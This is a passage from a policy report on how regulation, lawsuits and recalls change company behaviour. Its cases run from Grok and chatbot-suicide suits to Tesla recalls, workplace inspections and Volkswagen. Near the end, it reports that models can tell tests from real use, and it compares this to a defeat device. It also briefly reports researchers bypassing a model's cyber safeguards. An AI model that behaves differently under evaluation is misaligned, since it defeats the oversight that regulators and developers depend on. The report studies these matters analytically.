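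The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, before the Grok case, over other matters that included the blue checkmarks on users' accounts. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A fine for the Grok images could face the same opposition.

Fast corrections can also limit a regulator's options. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in Britain, but only while the service is breaking the law. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee that an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. He suggested a new power to make a company take urgent steps before an investigation ends. The current rule gives companies a good reason to stop a breach once a regulator notices it but less reason to prevent one, since a company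 that corrects itself in time faces at most a fine.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The EU's response to the scandal included a ban on undressing tools, in force since 2 December. In January the AI Act had no provision on nude images of adults beyond a duty to label deepfakes. The ban applies to the AI system itself, so it should cover Grok's app and website as well as its account on X.

Whether the EU needed the ban depends partly on what the Digital Services Act already covers. AI Forensics thought the Act didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, which would allow harmful features to move there. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it anyway. She doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously. Even if she is right about Grok, the Act's strictest duties apply only to very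 large platforms, and most undressing sites are much smaller.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" had little visible effect on its first day. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which seemed to have closed, was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement.

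That exception suggests the ban may work best on companies that European courts can easily reach. An anonymous operator abroad with no European assets has little to fear from a €35 million fine. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. This may be more effective than pursuing each site, because the operators need app stores and advertisements to find customers. But a check on the first day can't show whether a law works, and the three companies have hardly had time to reply.

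### Chatbots and suicide

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The central question was whether a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a user, as a manufacturer can be for a dangerous product.

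In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. This made the threat of damages much more credible for every company with a similar chatbot. But no jury decided whether Character.AI had caused the death, because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms.

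Character.AI had been changing its product throughout the case. On the day Garcia sued, it announced new measures, including a message directing users to a suicide-prevention line and a notice after an hour of use. It later gave teenagers a separate version of its model and let parents see how long their children spent on the app. In late October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations by 25 November.

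The age limit is the clearest sign that outside pressure can make a company give up customers it would have preferred to keep. Less than a tenth of users gave an age under 18, though they were perhaps a valuable group. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the limit. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California's governor had signed a law on them two weeks before the announcement, and two senators had just proposed banning them for minors. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators and recent news reports.

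OpenAI responded to its first case of this kind even faster. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Five weeks later, before any court had decided the case, it introduced parental controls, which let a parent set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and can alert the parent to signs of acute distress. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

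The Raines' complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored earlier that month after customers objected to losing it. The lawsuit gave the company a reason to make the model safer. OpenAI kept selling it and added protections around it.

OpenAI also published before-and-after figures in October 2025. In a test of more than a thousand difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared responses for the company found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI was defending itself in court at the time, and it chose the conversations and defined good behaviour. The figures are reasonable evidence that the model had changed, but they don't measure what happened to users.

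OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million people. Improving how the model responds to them could matter a great deal even if it helped only a small fraction.

A fall in deaths would still be very hard to detect. Suppose a service has a million teenage users, and 100 of them would die by suicide in an ordinary year, mostly for reasons unrelated to the service. Chance alone would often move that number by ten in either direction, so the yearly total couldn't show whether a new safeguard had prevented five deaths. The services also don't know which of their users have died. Researchers would do better to measure something more common, such as how often a distressed user contacts a crisis line or a relative after a conversation.

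California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must make it clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

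Many large services already referred users to crisis lines, so the law probably changed less at Character.AI and OpenAI than at smaller rivals that had never faced a lawsuit. Under ordinary product law, a family must show that a design was defective and caused the injury. The new law makes a claim easier to bring by giving families a specific duty to cite. But its strictest duties depend on the operator knowing a user's age, which could discourage careless companies from checking.

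From July 2027, chatbot operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at noticing distress, or that it is referring more users who aren't in distress.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped the sale of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic had also given a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

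The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The United States has no law for licensing frontier models, so the department used export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that officials had often sent such notices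 to companies selling semiconductors to China. But this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The legal basis was open to challenge. The Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its AI model answers a question from abroad. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. Anthropic complied anyway. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties, according to the Miami Herald, and a court case would probably have taken longer than the suspension did.

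The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. After the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

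Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious these bypasses are. The scale would be based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it.

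The order probably did not reduce the risk that prompted it. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested could write the same demonstration. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which could do both in the tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government hasn't published evidence against it.

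The suspension may have reduced other risks, since for almost three weeks nobody could use Fable 5 to look for a more serious weakness, and Anthropic had time to improve its defences. But the security partners lost a tool for finding flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic reports that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards considered them extremely strong. If the old ones were already that good, the order can't have added much protection.

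The case supports the earlier argument that withdrawing a product is a stronger threat than a fine. In late May, Anthropic was taking in about $129 million a day. It lost only part of this during the suspension because its other models remained available, but losing even 1% of one day's revenue would cost it more than California's maximum fine for a violation.

A strong penalty encourages precautions only if taking them makes the penalty less likely. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald. Another developer could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than good safeguards. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process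 set out in law. Such a process would be fairer, and developers would know which precautions would keep their products on the market.

The suspension order may have had more influence on later launches. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July. But officials might have asked for previews anyway, because President Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the suspension.

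### How much a before-and-after comparison can establish

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when a company makes one change and the result follows immediately. After X limited Grok's images to paying subscribers, verified users' share of requests rose from 22% to almost all of them, and no other cause is plausible. Testing the old and new versions of a model with the same questions also provides good evidence. OpenAI's figures would be stronger if an independent group had chosen the questions and kept them secret.

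A before-and-after comparison is less reliable when regulators act because a problem has become unusually bad. Suppose an internet craze produces 100 harmful images on Monday, 400 on Tuesday and 1,600 on Wednesday, when officials open an investigation. By the following week, the daily number has fallen to 300. The officials may have stopped the craze, or people may have become bored with it. Requests to Grok rose throughout December, so some of them would probably have stopped in January whatever governments did.

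A comparison group can help separate these explanations. The ban on undressing tools allows a fairly good comparison, because the sites can block European visitors while serving everyone else. In October the ten largest sites had about six million visits from the EU and 32 million from elsewhere. Suppose that by March EU visits fall by half, to three million, while other visits fall by a quarter, to 24 million. Without the ban, EU visits might also have fallen by a quarter, to 4.5 million. The ban would then account for the remaining drop of 1.5 million, half of the apparent effect.

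This estimate would be wrong if the two groups of visitors changed for different reasons. Europeans who hid their location would be counted as visitors from elsewhere, making the ban look more effective than it was. If the ban led a site to close worldwide, visits would fall everywhere and the ban would look less effective than it was. Britain would be a poor comparison because in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce their own measures against intimate deepfakes. Researchers would also need to check whether fewer visits meant fewer victims, perhaps by surveying schools, because one determined user can harm many people.

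A company's internal records might show why it acted, which none of these methods can do. If X's engineers began working on safeguards before any government contacted the company, the investigations can't have prompted the work, though fear of them might have. If the work began on the day of a regulator's letter, the evidence that regulation prompted it would be much stronger. The Commission's order to keep those records expires at the end of December 2026, and its investigation is still open.

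## Evidence from cars, medical devices and other regulated industries

Cars and medical devices had safety regulators long before they contained AI. The US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand a company's internal records, test its products and press it to issue a recall. It also makes companies report many crashes involving automated driving, so it can count harms in a way nobody yet does for chatbots. Better evidence comes from factories and restaurants, where researchers could compare hundreds of similar firms and inspections were sometimes assigned at random.

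### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Drivers are tempted to stop watching when a system usually works well. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. Foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

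NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and encouraged more trust than other carmakers' systems did. After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering just over two million cars. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update enlarged the warnings in some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could also choose a setting that made it more obvious when the automatic steering had switched off.

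According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 90% of the cars had received the remedy by the first report in spring 2024, and 98.8% by January 2026. Few recalls look so complete on paper. But on 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software:

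| Type of crash | Before the recall | In cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes hardly changed, which suggests that the update didn't work much better against one type than another, but twenty crashes are too few to rule out a difference. The totals don't show whether driving became safer, because the first column covers several years and the second only a few months.

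NHTSA gave other reasons for doubt in a letter to Tesla (*Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024)). When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting that made a steering shutdown more obvious was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while moving. Tesla had also released updates to address skidding and one kind of high-speed collision without including them in the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

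To measure the remedy's effect properly, NHTSA needed the number of crashes per mile. It asked Tesla how far cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy. Cars received the update at different times, so the agency could compare the two groups in the same week, with the same weather and traffic. If updated cars had two crashes per ten million miles and the others had three, the update would seem to have prevented a third of crashes. Drivers who install updates promptly may already be more careful, so a good analysis would also compare the same drivers before and after the update.

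More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears not to have published its conclusion. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, so the conclusion will mostly concern cars that people already own. NHTSA has far more data than any AI agency, yet it has spent longer judging the remedy than Tesla spent selling the remedied product.

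California got a quicker response by threatening Tesla's sales. In November 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The department ruled against Tesla two years later, in December 2025, and gave it 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer's licence for 30 days. Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in the state within that time, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" during the case. It is not known whether drivers now pay more attention.

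### Other software fixes in cars

A different Tesla fault seems to have almost disappeared after a fix. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and Tesla issued a software update early that year. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the case, and it received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). NHTSA closed the case in July, citing the low hazard to drivers (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). A fall this steep probably reflects a real improvement, though owners may also have tired of complaining or sold their cars.

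Tesla also changed its software while NHTSA was investigating Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car by phone. The agency found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. Tesla released six updates during the investigation, and NHTSA closed it in April 2026 without a recall (Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026)). Software updates are a cheap and fast way to improve safety, and the threat of a recall may be enough to make a company release them. But according to Electrek, Tesla had reported none of these crashes under the federal reporting rule when the investigation opened, so the agency had to learn about them from other sources.

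Updating every affected vehicle doesn't guarantee that the defect is fixed. Some robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall three weeks later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

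That majority shows that the update didn't eliminate the fault, but not that it failed to help. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the year after it, two-thirds would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo's fleet may also have grown, and schools were looking harder for violations. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. The most useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

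The inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, is at an earlier stage. It concerns poor camera visibility in sun glare or fog. In March 2026 NHTSA moved it to the step that usually precedes a recall, and it now covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA (2026) plans to examine that update along with six later incidents that may be related. The product is therefore changing while the agency studies it, as would happen with almost any frontier AI model.

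### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. A company can therefore legally sell a device that nobody has tried in a clinic.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). These early recalls are consistent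 with the FDA's checks missing faults that soon appeared in use.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether the maker had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on patients or on existing patient data. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10% of otherwise similar devices without validation would be. Makers that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways, so requiring all makers to test their devices might not reduce recalls by as much.

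Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. Their adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies, though the range is very wide (2.4 to 14.6). Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing companies to launch sooner.

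The study doesn't test that explanation, though it is plausible. It didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and people have many more chances to notice a fault in a scanner used by a thousand hospitals than in one used by ten. Large companies may also keep better records of complaints. Recalls don't measure injuries, and a company that promptly recalls a faulty device protects patients better than one that says nothing. The database also omits software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so a company that quietly corrected its mistakes would look safer than it was.

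Lee and colleagues propose either testing on patients before clearance or a temporary clearance that lapses if the maker doesn't supply confirming data. The temporary clearance would suit fast-changing AI products fairly well, because it would let them reach users early while giving the maker a commercial reason to find out whether they work.

### Random inspections of workplaces

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so inspected firms look more dangerous than others even if the inspections help. California's workplace-safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some employers in hazardous industries to inspect.

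*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that inspectors check, because an inspection can lead an employer to record injuries more fully, which would make injuries seem to rise.

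The study found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales, credit ratings or the firm's chance of survival. A sample of 818 workplaces could miss a small effect on survival, but the result is evidence against the claim that such enforcement ruins businesses. The study is also one of the few on outside pressure to cover every step from a rule to fewer injured people.

Later work broadly supports the finding but disagrees about how long the effect lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) studied a federal programme that targeted workplaces whose past injury rate was above a cut-off. It compared workplaces just above and just below the cut-off, which should be nearly identical apart from the inspections. Injuries that led to time off or lighter duties fell in the following year, but the study found no effect in later years or on other kinds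 of injury. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used random selection within a federal programme and found a longer effect. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The study estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

Publicity can extend the reach of a small inspectorate. From 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a threshold. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. The employers seem to have feared how their workers would react. Companies that train AI models also depend on staff who could leave, so publicity might work quite well on them too, provided that a regulator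 first finds a breach it can publicise.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

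About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so they had little to gain from pleasing a factory. Engineers later repeated the measurements at some factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate, so they had something to lose by lying for a factory.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

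The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The pollution limits and the regulator's powers stayed the same, but better information made the existing threat of punishment more believable. Because the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, it can't show which change mattered most. A reform that copied only the random assignment might achieve less.

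A second trial in Gujarat suggests that more inspection does not always help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists arranged for the regulator to roughly double its inspections at a random half of 960 factories. The extra visits found more violations but barely reduced pollution. The regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, which its officials were already good at finding, so extra visits to moderate offenders carried little threat.

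The audit trial is relevant to AI because developers often choose and pay the outside groups that test their models, as employers choose their auditors under New York City's hiring law. A regulator could collect fees from developers, assign the testers itself and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. However, few groups can test a frontier model, and many of them want future work from the developers. A discrepancy between two teams' results would also be weaker evidence of dishonesty than in Gujarat, which had an agreed instrument for measuring smoke, because two honest teams might disagree about whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack.

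### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in January 1998, weeks after a television exposé of dirty kitchens. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but now customers could see an A, B or C in the window. Cities within the county adopted the requirement at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to show their grade with others that didn't yet have to.

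*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Restaurants with an A grade gained about 5.7% in revenue, while those with a C lost about 1%. The paper also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. For years it was a leading example of disclosure reducing harm through the market.

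The finding that restaurant grades reduced illness hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better hospital data and added data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the whole region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, so the drop in illness as the outbreak ended looked like an effect of the grades.

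Scores can also rise without kitchens becoming cleaner. If a score of 90 earns an A, an inspector can avoid an argument by raising an 89 to a 90. Daniel Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades gave diners practically no information. The effect on revenue is still evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but it doesn't show that fewer of them got ill.

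Restaurants were a favourable setting for disclosure because diners who ignore a C grade risk food poisoning themselves, the grade is easy to understand, and another restaurant is usually nearby. If hygiene grades produced no detectable fall in illness even there, nobody should assume that safety ratings for AI models, especially ratings of misuse risk, reduce harm without evidence that they do.

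### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

Volkswagen passed US emissions tests by programming its diesel cars to behave differently while being tested. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The cars' software detected the test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide contained such software.

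Ordinary certification tests missed Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud for years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with emissions-measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road, while a BMW generally met it. The results, published in 2014, led regulators to question Volkswagen, which admitted the deception in September 2015.

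*The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2022) compared American counties with more and fewer of the Volkswagen cars rigged to cheat on emissions tests. Where cheating raised car exhaust by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and acute asthma attacks among children by 8%. Volkswagen paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs. Penalties that large were already possible, but they did little to deter the company while it thought nobody would measure its cars' emissions outside the laboratory. Since 2017 the EU has tested new types of car on the road as well as in the laboratory.

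AI developers could cheat in a similar way by submitting a specially prepared model. In April 2025 Meta entered a popular ranking with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. A regulator can guard against this by running unannounced tests on the model that customers use.

An AI model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, which is a harder problem. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. A model that has learned to be careful whenever a request looks like a test could pass the checks of both an honest developer and an honest regulator. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software and hide it, which left documents and witnesses for investigators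 to find, but there might be neither for a trained model. The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road would be sampling a model's behaviour in real use, with protection for users' privacy.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

The workplace study could detect a 9% fall because injuries are common and somebody files a claim for each one. Some AI harms can also be counted. Hospitals can record missed diagnoses, and businesses can count the files that a coding agent wrongly deletes. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If inspections reduced the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.9%, they would prevent one catastrophe in a thousand years on average, and no study could detect that. Researchers would have to count warning signs instead, such as thefts of model weights or successful attacks on safeguards. Aviation regulators learn from near misses in this way, but they learned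 which near misses matter from decades of crashes.

The small number of frontier developers is as serious an obstacle. Suppose a regulator chose three of six developers at random for strict inspection, and all three then had better safety records than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if inspection had no effect. Any less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence. Gujarat's trial had 473 factories, and even a much smaller one would have been more informative than the best possible trial of six companies.

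Frontier models also change faster than the products in these studies. A factory has roughly the same machines when the inspector returns, whereas a developer may have replaced its model twice by then. Autopilot shows that a regulator can fall behind even when the product lasts for years. But a developer, unlike a factory owner, can keep an exact copy of the old version, so an inspector could run the same secret test on both versions thousands of times.

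A developer can also fix an online model for every user at once, as Waymo did for its whole fleet. This makes a regulator's order more powerful for AI than for most physical goods, except when the model has been openly published.

These obstacles are smaller for the companies that use AI than for those that develop it. Thousands of employers use hiring software, and many hospitals use the same diagnostic tools. A city could choose at random which employers to inspect, then send matched fictitious applications to inspected and uninspected employers to compare discrimination. That would be close to the Californian design, because researchers could count the harm and would have enough similar firms to compare. Even with only a few developers, regulators could assign testers at random to many models and versions, and check whether independent testers report more faults than testers the developers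 chose. Results for models from the same developer wouldn't be fully independent of each other, but they would show whether the current practice of letting developers choose their testers hides faults.

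## Whether outside pressure can work without a change in developers' values

California's random inspections reduced workplace injuries without anyone first persuading employers to care more about their workers. The argument that outside pressure could do the same for AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies respond to costs and rewards.
2. Laws, courts and buyers can make safe conduct more profitable than unsafe conduct.
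3. Outsiders can specify safe conduct, and check for it, well enough.
4. Therefore, AI can be safe even if its developers don't care about safety.

Rules that work only some of the time, as they have in several older industries, are enough if "safe" means only that AI hurts fewer people than it otherwise would. Most of the disagreement is about whether outside pressure can ensure that no developer causes a catastrophe. For that, the third premise has to cover dangers that nobody has seen yet, in systems that outsiders may not know exist.

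### What makes the argument attractive

A law applies no matter who runs a company. Leaders leave, change their minds or run short of money, and outsiders can't observe their priorities directly. OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team got 1% to 2%, according to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026).

Rules also apply to the companies that most need them. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth, careless developer has a 2% chance, for a total of about 2.4%. Eliminating the four careful developers' risk entirely would lower the total only to 2%, while a rule that held the careless one to the same standard as the others would lower it to 0.5%. Persuasion probably works best on developers who already care about safety, so it would tend to produce the smaller improvement.

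A rule that applies to all developers also protects those that care about safety from losing business to those that don't. The argument therefore doesn't depend on developers being selfish.

### Whether penalties change what companies do

Research on corporate crime gives only limited support to the premise that penalties deter companies. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that punishments tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find that a measure worked. They also note that corporate offenders usually run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The results may therefore show only that weak threats of punishment don't deter companies.

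*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of measures to reduce offending by companies. Among measures that regulators used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently.

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it penalises. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From week 5 through week 16, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking ticket of 75 shekels.

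| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but can't decide between them. Parents may have limited their lateness because they didn't know what the centre would do about it, then taken the fine as a sign that nothing worse would follow. Or they may have felt guilty about exploiting a teacher's patience until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. In either case, a large enough fine would presumably have deterred them.

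"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that more parents picked up their children late after Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for lateness, and that lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. If companies behaved the same way, a small fine for cutting corners on safety could encourage the practice.

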